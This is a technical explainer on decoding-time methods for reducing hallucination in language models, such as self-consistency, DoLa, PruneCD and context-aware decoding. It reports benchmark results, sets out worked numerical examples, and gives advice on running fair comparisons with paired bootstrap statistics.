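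Fan and colleagues found that temperature had almost no effect on hallucination rates on HalluHard. The average rate for GLM-4.7-thinking was 77.1% at temperature 0, 77.2% at 0.6 and 77.5% at 1. For Claude Opus 4.5 it was 60.0% at temperature 0 and 59.6% at 1. The rates for single subjects changed more, but in no consistent direction. For example, as temperature rose, GLM's rate on legal questions fell from 67.7% to 64.6% and then rose to 69.4%. A test of this size could miss a difference of a couple of points but not a large one. Fan and colleagues also cite a 2025 study of clinical questions by Omar and colleagues, in which a temperature of zero did not significantly reduce hallucinations either.

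These results are compatible, because the studies tested different tasks and models. In FaithDial, the supplied text makes the right continuation probable, so random sampling mostly adds errors. HalluHard's questions are about obscure cases and papers, where the model's most probable answer is often false. Greedy decoding may remove some errors there but produce others every time, leaving the total about the same.

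Many of the 37 models were also small or had no instruction tuning, and such models probably spread their probability over more tokens than Opus 4.5 does. HalluHard also counts a true statement as a hallucination if its citation is wrong, while several of Kulkarni and colleagues' metrics compare the wording or meaning of an answer with a reference text. Neither study shows which of these differences matters most.

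A low temperature is therefore worth trying on a small open model that answers from supplied documents. HalluHard's results suggest it will make little difference for a large model answering obscure questions from memory.

### The cost of less randomness

The most obvious drawback of greedy decoding is repetition. Lee and colleagues measured a repetition rate of 15.9% for greedy decoding and 0.1% for top-p, even with a base model of 530 billion parameters. In one example, the model stated how many Americans would be diagnosed with lung cancer that year, then repeated the sentence until it reached the length limit. Counting each repetition as another true claim would lower the measured hallucination rate for this text, so testers should remove duplicate claims before calculating the rate.

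Chat models probably repeat themselves less, but some still don't suit a low temperature. Google strongly recommends keeping Gemini 3 at its default of 1.0 and warns that lower values may cause looping or worse performance, particularly in mathematics and reasoning. Fan and colleagues quote this guidance and therefore left Gemini at 1.0, while setting most other models to 0. Testers should check the maker's advice before using greedy decoding as a baseline, since a new method could look good only because the baseline performed badly.

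Greedy decoding also removes variety, so a user who asks for another slogan or story gets the same one again. It can hide uncertainty too. DeepSeek-V3 gave a different birthday for Kalai in each of three attempts, which is a warning that none of the dates is reliable. With greedy decoding, the user would see only one date.

### Keeping what several drafts share

Self-consistency methods make use of that disagreement. They sample several drafts and favour the details that recur, because invented details tend to vary more than remembered ones. Cheng, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Integrative Decoding*, express the idea as a score for each statement s, given k drafts:

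support for s = (1/k) × Σ P(draft j supports s)

Comparing drafts can work better than greedy decoding because greedy decoding follows only one wording. Suppose 40% of drafts begin with the same phrase, and 70% of those go on to say Paris and 30% Versailles. The other 60% begin in less common ways, and 80% of those say Versailles. Greedy decoding would choose the most common opening and then Paris, even though 60% of all drafts say Versailles. A majority vote would choose Versailles 68% of the time with five drafts and 79% with fifteen.

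Voting is easy when the answer is a single word, but two long answers rarely match exactly. Malon and Zhu (2024), in *Self-Consistent Decoding for More Factual Open Responses*, deal with this by voting on one sentence at a time:

1. The model samples five versions of the next sentence.
2. A program scores each version by how many of the five contain each of its tokens, averaged over the tokens. If four versions say "Versailles" and one says "Paris", those words score 4 and 1.
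3. The program rejects any version without a subject and a verb, and adds the highest-scoring one to the answer.
4. The model continues from that sentence, and the process repeats until one of the samples ends the answer.

The score is quick to calculate, so most of the computation goes into generating the five answers. But the score gives "the" as much weight as a date, so a sentence can score well just by using common words.

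Malon and Zhu tested the method only on summaries of news articles, so their results concern faithfulness. When Llama 2 summarised CNN and Daily Mail articles, the method scored 0.619 on an automatic check of whether the article supported the summary, compared with 0.447 for greedy decoding and 0.474 for beam search. On a second metric, based on questions and answers, the method scored only slightly higher than beam search (0.642 to 0.637), and beam search scored higher on the other set of articles and for another model, Mistral.

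People who checked summaries of 50 articles found smaller gains than the first metric showed. On the CNN and Daily Mail articles, they judged 74.7% of the new method's sentences free of errors, compared with 69.0% for beam search. On the BBC articles, the two methods were nearly equal, at 74.1% and 73.9%, and the new method produced fewer unsupported sentences but more that contradicted the article. They did not check greedy decoding.

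Integrative Decoding combines the drafts token by token instead. The model first samples several drafts. For each one, a program builds a new prompt containing the question, the draft, and the question again. The model processes all these prompts in parallel, and at each position the program adds up the logarithms of the probabilities and picks the token with the highest total:

next token = the token y that maximises Σ log P(y | question, draft j, question, answer so far)

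Every copy then continues from the same token, so the result is a single new answer. Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. If three copies give Versailles 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2, and Paris 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7, the products are 0.084 and 0.042, and Versailles wins. A token that any copy gives a probability near zero is unlikely to be chosen, even if its probability is high in the others.

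Cheng and colleagues tested the method on six open chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. It raised the share of truthful answers on TruthfulQA by 3.7 to 10 points compared with greedy decoding. When Llama 3 had to list five achievements of a computer scientist, the average number it got right rose from 1.28 to 2.00. DoLa, a contrastive method used as a baseline, barely differed from greedy decoding.

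The LongFact results are the most useful because they show how much information the answers contained. For Gemma 2, the share of true claims rose from 95.7% to 97.1%, and the number of true claims per answer rose from roughly 75 to 89. Asking a model to reflect on its drafts and write a new answer often reduced how much the answer said. With GLM-4, this raised the share of true claims by 1.5 points but cut recall from 62.7% to 36.8%.

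GPT-4-turbo also compared the coherence of answers from Integrative Decoding and greedy decoding. It rated 73% to 83% of the pairs as ties, and Integrative Decoding won more often than it lost for four of the six models. This is encouraging, but the answers came from TruthfulQA and were only about a sentence long, and coherence is one part of general quality. The test therefore doesn't show whether readers would like the long answers as much.

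With four drafts, the method took about 11 times as long per token as greedy decoding. The gains grew with the number of drafts, up to the 16 used for LongFact, so the best results took even longer.

Chang, Cao and Lin (2025), in *Monitoring Decoding*, could not reproduce the gains consistently. They ran Integrative Decoding on three models and three sets of factual questions, and it did worse than greedy decoding in six of the nine comparisons. For Llama 3 on TruthfulQA, Cheng and colleagues reported a rise from 53.4% to 63.4%, while Chang and colleagues measured a fall from 43.6% to 41.9%. The two groups used different graders and may have used different settings. Each group was also comparing its own method with others, and had more reason to tune its own. An independent comparison would be better evidence than either group's results.

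Voting can't reliably correct an error that the model makes in most drafts. If 60% of drafts wrongly say Paris and 40% say Versailles, the majority says Paris 68% of the time with five drafts and 79% with fifteen, so the extra computation makes the false answer more likely. If every draft says Paris, there is no disagreement to reveal the error.

### Checking an answer while the model writes it

Monitoring Decoding tries to catch such errors by consulting a second, larger model. Chang and colleagues give an example in which the sampled answers repeat the false token "24" with very high probability. Replacing that one token with "It" was enough for the model to continue correctly. They therefore look for the few tokens that cause an error and leave the rest of the answer alone:

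1. The model writes a short run of tokens.
2. For each token, a program divides the larger model's probability by the smaller model's. It combines these ratios into one score, giving earlier tokens more weight.
3. If the score is high enough, the run stays and the model continues.
4. If the score is too low, the program rebuilds the run one token at a time. It tries the smaller model's most probable tokens at each position, and keeps the few versions with the highest ratios until it can choose the best.

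Suppose the smaller model gives Paris a probability of 0.60 and Versailles 0.30, while the larger one gives them 0.10 and 0.80. The ratio of the larger model's probability to the smaller's is about 0.17 for Paris and 2.7 for Versailles, so the program would replace Paris with Versailles. In the main experiments, though, the program tried only two tokens at each position, so it would not have tried Versailles if that had been the smaller model's third choice.

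The method beat greedy decoding on all three sets of factual questions for all three models.

| Model | Larger model used as monitor | TruthfulQA, truthful answers | TriviaQA, correct answers | NQ-Open, correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 70B | 38.2% → 44.1% | 64.8% → 72.1% | 36.6% → 40.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B | 43.6% → 47.1% | 72.4% → 80.8% | 39.6% → 47.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 27B | 45.5% → 54.7% | 54.0% → 64.6% | 23.0% → 31.0% |

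On TruthfulQA, the share of informative answers changed little for the Llama models and rose for Gemma, so the models did not become more truthful by becoming less informative. But TriviaQA and NQ-Open have short answers, and on TriviaQA an answer counts as correct if the right words appear anywhere in it, even alongside a false statement.

The larger monitor also makes the comparison with greedy decoding hard to interpret. It has about 9 to 14 times as many parameters as the model it checks, and presumably knows more. The main results don't compare the method with having the larger model answer the question itself, so we can't tell from them whether the method is better than switching to the larger model.

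Chang and colleagues report that the method takes 5.7 times as long per token as greedy decoding, compared with 9.2 times for Integrative Decoding with eight drafts. But their figure for tokens per second implies a slowdown of only about 2.7 times, so the true slowdown is unclear. The method also requires enough memory to run both models.

Monitoring Decoding can correct an error that appears in every draft, but only if the larger model gives that error a lower probability than the smaller model does. The two models come from the same family and were probably trained on much of the same text, so they are likely to share some mistakes. If the larger model also gives Paris a probability of 0.60, the ratio is 1 and the wrong town stays in the answer.

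## Decoding by contrasting two predictions

Monitoring Decoding compares two models to find the tokens that need replacing. Contrastive decoding makes a similar comparison for every token. It takes one prediction from a better predictor and one from a worse predictor, and scores each token by how much more the better one favours it:

score = ln P(token, better predictor) − ln P(token, worse predictor)

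*Contrastive Decoding* (Li, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method to make text more coherent rather than more accurate. The better predictor was OPT-13B, with 13 billion parameters, and the worse one was OPT-125M, a model from the same family about a hundredth of the size. Small models repeat themselves and drift off topic more than large ones, so subtracting the small model's prediction should remove some of the repetition and drift from the large model's text. On average, people who judged coherence preferred the result 2.6 times as often as text from top-p sampling. The method may also reduce hallucination. A small model has learned fewer facts, so a token that only the large model favours may well reflect a fact the small one hasn't learned.

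### The plausibility constraint

A language model processes text through a series of layers. In this invented example, the model is completing the sentence "The capital of Washington State is", and its final layer predicts the next word better than an early layer does.

| Next token | Final layer | Early layer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle | 0.50 | 0.60 | −0.18 |
| Olympia (true) | 0.40 | 0.10 | 1.39 |
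| A stray token | 0.02 | 0.001 | 3.00 |

Greedy decoding would choose Seattle. The contrast puts Olympia ahead of Seattle, because Olympia's probability quadruples between the two layers while Seattle's falls. But the stray token scores highest, because its probability rises twentyfold, from 0.1% to 2%.

To prevent this, Li and colleagues added a plausibility constraint, which keeps a token only if the better predictor gives it a large enough probability:

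P(token, better predictor) ≥ α × highest probability from the better predictor

Li and colleagues set α to 0.1. In the example, the cutoff is a tenth of 0.50, or 0.05, which excludes the stray token and leaves Olympia with the highest score. In one of their real examples, the large model gave the token "NetMessage" a probability of three in a billion, but the small model gave it a probability so much lower that "NetMessage" outscored every sensible continuation.

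The constraint also protects easy choices. After "unic", both models gave "orn" a probability of about 99%, so its score was almost zero and many bad continuations scored higher. None of them had close to a tenth of that probability, so the constraint left "orn" as the only candidate. With α at 0.1, this happens whenever the better predictor gives one token a probability above about 91%, because no other token can then reach a tenth of it. The contrast therefore can't change a token that the better predictor is nearly certain of, even if that token is wrong.

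Between those extremes, the score rewards the token whose probability grew by the largest factor, whether or not it is correct. Suppose both layers gave Olympia 0.50, and Tacoma rose from 0.02 in the early layer to 0.10 in the final one. Tacoma would pass the constraint and beat Olympia by 1.61 to 0, although the final layer gave Olympia five times the probability. In *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, a review of 116 works, Huang (2026) points out that a token's growth across layers can reflect a fact, an instruction, or a mistake in which the model is becoming more confident.

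The same thing can happen when the choice of word doesn't affect factual accuracy. In "Workers ___ the canal", both layers might give "dug" 0.45 and "built" 0.40, while "excavated" rises from 0.01 to 0.06. The contrast would select "excavated". One such word does no harm, but an answer full of them could sound stiff.

### DoLa

Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *DoLa*, took both predictions from a single model. DoLa stands for Decoding by Contrasting Layers, and it chooses each token as follows:

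1. The model processes the text so far through all its layers, of which LLaMA-7B has 32. Normally a program converts only the final layer's output into token probabilities. DoLa applies the same conversion to a set of earlier layers.
2. For each of those layers, the program measures how much its probabilities differ from the final ones, and picks the layer that differs most.
3. It subtracts the logarithms of that layer's probabilities from those of the final layer, with a plausibility constraint of 0.1. It then turns the scores back into probabilities, which in the Washington example gives Olympia 83% and Seattle 17%.
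4. A repetition penalty of 1.2 makes tokens that have already appeared less likely. Chuang and colleagues added it because the contrast sometimes made models repeat earlier sentences, especially in long chains of reasoning.

The measure in the second step is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If P is the final layer's distribution, Q is the early layer's, and M is the average of the two, then:

divergence = ½ × Σ P ln(P / M) + ½ × Σ Q ln(Q / M)

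It is zero when the two layers agree completely and 0.69 when they have no likely tokens in common.

The method assumes that a model settles grammar in its early layers and adds facts later. When LLaMA-7B answered a question about the first Nigerian to win a Nobel Prize, its predictions for "Wole Soyinka" and "1986" were still changing in the last few layers, while those for words like "was" and "the" had settled by the middle. Across 3,250 examples of text with labelled names, the first layer differed most from the final one for 76% of tokens outside names, but only 36% of tokens in names.

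Choosing from the upper layers worked best for the short answers of TruthfulQA, and choosing from the lower layers worked best for longer passages and reasoning. Choosing a layer at random made three of the four LLaMA models worse than ordinary decoding at picking the true continuation of a paragraph. *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes choosing the layer by the model's attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token influences the next one.

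DoLa's best-known result is on TruthfulQA, where it raised the share of answers that were both truthful and informative by 12 to 17 percentage points, as graded by a version of GPT-3 trained for the task. An answer of "I have no comment" counts as truthful but uninformative.

| Model | Decoding | Truthful | Informative | Both | "I have no comment" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | Greedy | 30.4% | 96.3% | 26.9% | 2.9% |
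| | DoLa | 42.1% | 98.3% | 40.8% | 0.6% |
| LLaMA-13B | Greedy | 38.8% | 93.6% | 32.4% | 6.7% |
| | DoLa | 48.8% | 94.9% | 44.6% | 2.1% |
| LLaMA-33B | Greedy | 62.5% | 69.0% | 31.7% | 38.1% |
| | DoLa | 56.4% | 92.4% | 49.1% | 8.2% |
| LLaMA-65B | Greedy | 50.2% | 84.5% | 34.8% | 19.1% |
| | DoLa | 54.3% | 94.7% | 49.2% | 4.8% |

The two smaller models became more truthful, by 10 to 12 points. The largest combined gain, for LLaMA-33B, came instead from answering more questions. With greedy decoding, this model declined to comment on 38% of the questions, and DoLa made it answer most of them. Its untruthful answers rose from 37.5% to 43.6% of all questions. For example, it had declined to comment on the effects of red shoes, but with DoLa it replied that they make it harder to hide. DoLa also produced many more true informative answers, and the share of informative answers that were true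 rose from 46% to 53%.

Chuang and colleagues also checked general quality. GPT-4 compared answers to 80 open-ended chat questions and preferred DoLa's, especially for the 13B and 33B models. They then had GPT-4 rate only grammar and cohesion out of ten, ignoring factual accuracy. The average rose from 6.44 to 6.96 for LLaMA-7B and by almost a full point for the 13B and 33B models, and barely changed for LLaMA-65B (8.04 to 8.01). These ratings suggest that the contrast did not make the writing worse. But the 2023 LLaMA models had no instruction tuning, and such models often produce repetitive text, so the repetition penalty may explain some of the gain. In the examples where GPT-4 preferred the ordinary answer, DoLa's sometimes had more factual detail but was less relevant to the question.

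DoLa adds little computation because the model computes the early layers' outputs anyway. It took 1% to 8% longer per token than greedy decoding, while Integrative Decoding took about 11 times as long. But DoLa needs a model large enough to store different knowledge in different layers. On GPT-2 Medium, which has 335 million parameters, it cut accuracy at choosing the correct continuation of a news article from 41.0% to 22.2%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing among the four options.

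### A smaller model as the worse predictor

Chuang and colleagues also tested the original form of contrastive decoding, with LLaMA-7B as the worse predictor for the larger models. It raised the share of LLaMA-33B's answers that were truthful from 62.5% to 81.5%, far above DoLa's result, but 62.7% of the answers were now "I have no comment" and only 45.0% were informative.

The researchers suspect that this happened because the prompt told the models to reply "I have no comment" in some cases, and the larger model followed instructions better than the smaller one. The contrast strengthens every difference between the two models, including differences that have nothing to do with facts. If the larger model is more likely to hedge, the contrast will make it hedge even more.

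Subtracting a smaller model's prediction can also damage reasoning, for a similar reason. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, subtracting LLaMA-7B's prediction reduced LLaMA-65B's accuracy from 51.2% to 44.0%. LLaMA-7B can do some arithmetic, so many of the tokens to which it gives high probability are correct, and the subtraction penalises them. A much smaller model is right less often, so subtracting its prediction does less damage, but even with a model of 1.3 billion parameters, most of the larger models did no better than with ordinary decoding.

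The operator also has to keep a second model in memory and run it for every token. This adds little memory use and computation when the second model is a hundredth the size of the first, as in Li and colleagues' test, but considerably more when a 7B model runs alongside a 13B one.

### A copy that hallucinates more

An ideal worse predictor would have all of the better one's skills and differ only in stating more falsehoods. Induce-then-contrast decoding tries to build one. As *DHI* (2026) describes it, the method trains a copy of the model on false statements, or prompts the model to hallucinate, and then subtracts the resulting prediction. *DHI* itself trains the worse copy on true data with an altered objective, so it doesn't need a collection of falsehoods. *HICD* (2025) produces the worse prediction by dispersing the model's attention.

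HICD uses a weighted version of the score, in which γ sets the strength of the contrast:

score = (1 + γ) × ln P(token, better predictor) − γ × ln P(token, worse predictor)

At γ = 0 this is ordinary decoding. At γ = 1, the scores in the Washington example are −0.88 for Seattle, 0.47 for Olympia and −0.92 for the stray token, so Olympia scores highest even without a plausibility constraint. This version gives more weight to the better predictor's own probability, so a token with a very low probability under that predictor needs a much larger advantage to be chosen.

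It is hard to make the copy worse at facts alone. Huang warns that a weakened copy may also lose ordinary language ability. The contrast would then favour some words merely because the copy had become bad at grammar, which could obscure the signal about facts. Training can also change the copy's style. If the copy is trained on confident false statements, it will seldom produce "probably" or "reportedly", and the contrast could push the original model towards those words, so that its answers would contain fewer confident errors but more hedging.

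A prompted copy needs no training, but the model still has to process two versions of the text for each token. A trained copy adds the compute for training it, and perhaps the memory for a second set of weights.

### A pruned copy

Yu, Lee and colleagues (2025) argue in *PruneCD* that the early layers of current models are a poor choice for the weaker prediction in the contrast, because they spread probability almost evenly across the vocabulary. They tested this on the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B with 1,000 trivia questions. The final layer's entropy averaged 1.37, while that of the early layers DoLa used averaged 11.75, just below the maximum of 11.76 for a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. On average, the early layer's top 25 tokens included fewer than one of the final layer's top 25.

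A flat prediction gives every token the same probability, so subtracting it changes nothing and the method becomes ordinary decoding. DoLa makes this more likely because it selects the layer whose prediction differs most from the final layer's, which is often the layer that has done the least processing. This may be why DoLa barely differed from greedy decoding in Cheng and colleagues' tests of newer chat models.

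PruneCD makes the worse predictor by removing a few layers from the middle of the model. Yu and colleagues removed one layer at a time, measured accuracy on TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions, and picked the layers whose removal lowered it most. This takes 32 tests for a 32-layer model, whereas testing every set of four layers would take 35,960. The pruned model's predictions had an entropy of 2.27 and shared, on average, 15.5 of their top 25 tokens with the full model's, so they were worse but still sensible.

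| Llama 3.1 8B | Greedy | DoLa | PruneCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, truthful | 88.9% | 79.1% | 92.8% |
| TruthfulQA, informative | 42.0% | 66.5% | 85.2% |
| TruthfulQA, both | 37.3% | 52.6% | 79.0% |
| TriviaQA, correct | 67.0% | 67.3% | 67.5% |
| Natural Questions, correct | 37.0% | 37.3% | 37.6% |
| GSM8K, correct | 77.2% | 78.2% | 81.4% |

PruneCD more than doubled the share of TruthfulQA answers that were both truthful and informative, but it raised scores on ordinary factual questions by only about half a point. Most of the TruthfulQA gain came from the model giving informative answers where it had given none before. On Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest model tested, PruneCD lowered the share of truthful answers from 73.4% to 66.5%. Yu and colleagues also used TruthfulQA questions to choose which layers to remove. The half-point gains are the better guide for someone who wants fewer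 false names and dates.

The table shows that DoLa lowered truthfulness on TruthfulQA by almost ten points, which is puzzling if its early-layer predictions are flat. However, the flatness test used different questions, and the program may have chosen other layers for TruthfulQA. The repetition penalty might also contribute. If it applies to words in the prompt, and the prompt includes "I have no comment" as a possible reply, the penalty makes that reply less likely regardless of the contrast. Running greedy decoding with the same penalty would show whether the penalty contributes to the drop.

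GPT-4o judged the general quality of answers to the 80 chat questions, comparing PruneCD with greedy decoding in both orders. PruneCD won 111 of the 160 comparisons, tied 21 and lost 28. It evidently did not make the answers obviously clumsy or unhelpful, although a judge of general quality could have missed new factual errors. The layers PruneCD removes presumably do more than store facts, and the contrast will exaggerate their other effects too. The model has to run twice for each token, but a program can process both versions together, so speed fell only from 35.8 to 33.7 tokens a second. The second run needs some extra memory, which could matter for a service that handles many requests at once.

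### With and without a supplied passage

Contrasting has a clearer purpose when the user supplies a passage for the model to follow. In context-aware decoding, the better predictor is the model with the passage in its prompt, and the worse one is the same model without it. Both have the same knowledge and writing ability, so their predictions differ almost entirely because of the passage. *Trusting Your Evidence* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2023) found that this method made summaries from several model families more faithful, including a 14.3% gain for LLaMA on factuality metrics.

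The contrast makes answers more faithful to the passage, whether or not the passage is correct. If the passage contains a wrong date, seeing the passage probably raises that date's probability more than any other token's, so the contrast will strengthen the error. Huang therefore recommends testing such methods with correct passages, misleading passages, and passages that don't contain the answer.

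The invented example below shows how the method works and how it can go wrong. A user asks who runs a company, and the model learned in training that Novak does. In the first case, the passage says that Ruiz has taken over. In the second, it confirms that Novak is in charge and mentions Ruiz as deputy. The contrast strength γ is 1.

| Passage | Name | With passage | Without passage | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
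| Ruiz has taken over | Novak | 0.55 | 0.80 | −0.97 |
| | Ruiz (correct) | 0.40 | 0.01 | 2.77 |
| Novak is in charge, Ruiz is deputy | Novak (correct) | 0.80 | 0.80 | −0.22 |
| | Ruiz | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

In the first case, the contrast corrects an outdated answer. In the second, it replaces a right answer with a wrong one, because the model already gave Novak a high probability, which the passage could not raise. Halving the strength to 0.5 gives the right name in both cases.

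### Right answers that the contrast spoils

Two papers from late 2026 measure this problem and propose remedies. They share two authors and use the same results for ordinary sampling and context-aware decoding, so they aren't independent checks on each other. Both tested six instruction-tuned models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. The researchers who built the test sets changed a fact in some passages so that the right answer contradicted what the model had learned in training. One such passage says that Paige O'Hara plays Captain Phasma in *Star Wars*. The other passages state the true fact.

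Strengthening the contrast helped with the altered passages and harmed the ordinary ones. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Accept or Repair*, report these changes for context-aware decoding, in points compared with sampling:

| Contrast strength | Altered passages | Ordinary passages |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | +3.7 | +0.2 |
| 0.5 | +5.9 | −0.1 |
| 1 | +7.8 | −2.1 |
| 2 | +8.0 | −7.7 |

A service whose documents mostly agree with what the model remembers could therefore lose accuracy at a strength that looks best on altered passages.

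Lee, Park and Lim (2026), in *Two Views, Two Strengths*, found that on ordinary passages at a strength of 1, context-aware decoding corrected 15.0% of the wrong answers but spoiled 7.1% of the right ones. At those rates, if 80 of 100 answers start out right, it corrects three and spoils nearly six. In one case, the passage said that Rashida Jones played Zooey Rice in a film, but when asked who played the character, the model answered "Zooey Rice". The contrast is meant to tie the model to its source, but it can also make the model decline unnecessarily. When asked when the US hockey team won the Olympics, the model replied "not provided", although the passage gave the years.

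Their remedy, factorized contrastive decoding, starts from the observation that context-aware decoding changes two things at once. It removes the passage and also the instruction to use it. They separate the two by running the model on three prompts: the original, one with an instruction to ignore the passage, and one with an unrelated passage. With the strengths they chose, the score is:

score = ln P + 1.0 × (ln P − ln P with opposite instruction) + 0.5 × (ln P − ln P with unrelated passage)

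The instruction gets the larger weight because its effect is more selective. Replacing the passage typically changed the model's predictions about 22 times as much as replacing the instruction did. But when the passage agreed with the model's memory, the effect of replacing the instruction shrank by 59%, compared with 31% for the passage. Strengthening the instruction therefore mostly affects questions where the passage and the model's memory disagree. On ordinary passages, the method made 3.7% of right answers wrong, about half as many as context-aware decoding did.

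Lee, Lee and colleagues' procedure, called Accept-or-Repair, avoids the contrast unless the first answer looks unsupported:

1. The model answers normally. If the answer's exact words occur in the passage, the program keeps it.
2. Otherwise, the model answers again without the passage, which reveals what it remembers.
3. The model then tries context-aware decoding and, if necessary, a contrast with an instruction to ignore the passage. The program returns the first answer whose words occur in the passage, and rejects any that repeat the remembered answer when the passage favours another.
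4. If neither attempt qualifies, the program falls back on the first usable answer that it hasn't rejected.

The procedure made four of 24,639 correct first answers on ordinary passages incorrect. Under an exact-match definition of a correct answer, which is stricter than the one used for the 7.1% figure, context-aware decoding made 12.2% of correct first answers incorrect, and sampling a second answer made 2.7% incorrect.

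The table gives average scores out of 100 for the six models. The scores measure how closely an answer's words match the expected answer or, for multiple-choice questions, accuracy.

| Method | Altered passages | Ordinary passages |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 60.3 | 74.7 |
| Sampling, with a strict instruction to follow the passage | 62.5 | 74.6 |
| Context-aware decoding | 68.1 | 72.6 |
| Factorized contrastive decoding | 67.4 | 75.5 |
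| Accept-or-Repair | 72.8 | 77.0 |

The strict instruction costs almost nothing and achieves a small part of the gain, so it is worth trying first.

Greedy decoding is another alternative that takes little compute, and both papers compared their methods with it. On Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, greedy decoding averaged 64.1 over the two kinds of passage, context-aware decoding 67.4, and factorized contrastive decoding 70.6. The factorized method's 6.5-point gain over greedy decoding is almost the same as its gain over sampling on those two models, so it doesn't come from removing randomness. In a separate comparison on four models, Accept-or-Repair raised the average from 66.6 to 73.9, while context-aware decoding raised it to 67.3.

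The factorized method took 3.1 times as long as sampling because the model processes three prompts for every token. On ordinary passages, Accept-or-Repair kept more than 80% of the first answers and repaired only the rest, so it took about 1.3 times as long as sampling, roughly the same as context-aware decoding.

Accept-or-Repair depends on a crude check of whether the answer appears in the passage. The check would accept "Zooey Rice" because the name occurs there, and it would reject a correct paraphrase. On ordinary passages, about 15% of the answers it kept were mostly or entirely wrong. The check suits questions with answers of a few words, and a version for single sentences also beat sampling. It is less suited to long answers, which combine and reword information from across the passage.

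Almost all the evidence in both papers concerns such short answers, so it doesn't show whether the contrast makes longer ones awkward to read. The contrast may have a wider effect, since the factorized method shortened Mistral's answers from 10.4 tokens to 7.5 on average, often by replacing a full sentence with a phrase. Conversations are also harder to handle, because the relevant text may be spread over several turns. An operator would then have to decide which parts to remove from the second prompt, and removing an earlier question along with its source could change what the user appears to be asking.

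## Running a fair comparison of hallucination and quality

To recommend a decoding method, a tester needs to show that it lowers hallucination by a useful amount without noticeably reducing quality. This requires ruling out both chance as the explanation for the drop in hallucination and any quality loss large enough to matter. Ruling out such a loss usually takes more conversations than testers expect.

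### Decisions to make before the test

Almost every choice in such a test can favour one method, so the tester should write them all down before seeing any results. This hypothetical plan is for a team that wants to try contrastive decoding in a chat assistant.

| Decision | The team's choice |
|---|---|
| Questions for hallucination | 600 three-turn conversations about real but little-known facts, with every user question written in advance |
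| Questions for quality | The 80 two-turn conversations of MT-Bench |
| Hallucination judge | Checks five claims per answer against saved web pages |
| Quality judge | Follows the original MT-Bench instructions and scores out of 10 |
| Smallest useful drop in hallucination | 3 percentage points |
| Quality margin (largest acceptable loss) | 0.3 points |
| Supported claims per answer | At least 95% of the baseline's |
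| Baselines | Greedy decoding and the best of a few temperature and top-p settings |
| Length limit | 1,000 tokens per answer for every method |

The team will count hallucination as down only if the measured drop is at least 3 points and its 95% interval excludes zero. A 95% interval is a range calculated so that it contains the true difference in about 95% of such tests. The team set the 3-point threshold to avoid adopting a slower method for a difference nobody would notice. It also set a minimum for supported claims, because a method can lower the hallucination rate by making the model say less.

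The quality margin is harder to choose. Axelsson (2025), in *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions*, suggests deciding how much worse a new treatment could be and still be worth having for its other benefits. He adds that researchers shouldn't dismiss a difference as unimportant if their field would celebrate a gain of the same size. By that standard, a margin of 0.3 points on MT-Bench is generous, since leading models often differ by less than half a point (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026, *CyclicJudge*).

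*Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) shows one way to justify a margin. It compares compressed versions of coding models and allows a loss of 3 percentage points, which is less than the smallest gain from moving up to a larger model (5.2 points). Its verdicts stay the same for any margin from 2.6 to 3.1 points. That range is narrow, but reporting it helps readers with a stricter standard see how much the verdicts depend on the margin.

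### Baselines, tuning and length

A fair comparison includes other ordinary decoding settings as well as greedy decoding, the obvious baseline, because one of those settings may work better than greedy. If a new method only does as well as sampling at a temperature of 0.3, it isn't worth any extra computation.

The dispute over min-p shows how uneven tuning can make one method look better than it is. Min-p samples from the tokens that pass contrastive decoding's plausibility constraint, without using a contrast. Its inventors reported better quality and diversity than with other samplers. Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, found that one of the comparisons behind this claim had tried about twice as many settings for min-p as for top-p, and about ten times as many as for plain temperature sampling. When they tested the samplers on school mathematics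 problems with equal numbers of settings, min-p did no better than the others, except on 2 of 12 models with one version of the prompt.

Trying more settings raises a method's best score, even when all the settings are equally good. Suppose the random error in each measured score has a standard deviation of one point. The best of two scores will then be about 0.6 points too high on average, and the best of twenty about 1.9 points too high. A method tried with twenty settings will therefore score about 1.3 points higher on average than an equally good method tried with two.

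The team should choose each method's settings on questions outside the test set, trying the same number of settings for each method, and run only the chosen settings on the test questions. If it tests several new methods, it should also correct for the number of comparisons. In the human ratings that min-p's inventors collected, Schaeffer and colleagues found that min-p scored significantly higher in 5 of 12 comparisons, but in only 1 after such a correction.

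Every method also needs the same prompt, repetition penalty and length limit. In *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, Sun tested a method in which the model revises its own first answer. The program allowed 128 tokens for the first answer and 256 for the revision. As a result, 595 of the 817 first answers stopped mid-sentence, compared with 99 of the revisions, so the comparison was partly between unfinished and finished answers.

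The team should save every answer, along with the judge's replies and the evidence. Sun later re-scored answers with new judges, but the answers from one of the most successful methods, which had the model reason step by step, were missing. As a result, nobody can tell whether that method's gain would hold up under another judge.

### The paired bootstrap

Because every method answers the same questions, the team can compare the methods conversation by conversation. This pairing removes much of the variation caused by differences in question difficulty. If two methods' scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the difference between them. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends pairing wherever possible because the added precision requires no extra data.

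A paired bootstrap estimates how much the result depends on which conversations are in the test. The counts below are invented and cover five conversations, but a real test needs far more.

| Conversation | Baseline: false claims / all claims | New method: false claims / all claims |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 / 10 | 1 / 9 |
| B | 1 / 12 | 1 / 12 |
| C | 4 / 10 | 2 / 8 |
| D | 0 / 8 | 1 / 8 |
| E | 2 / 10 | 1 / 10 |
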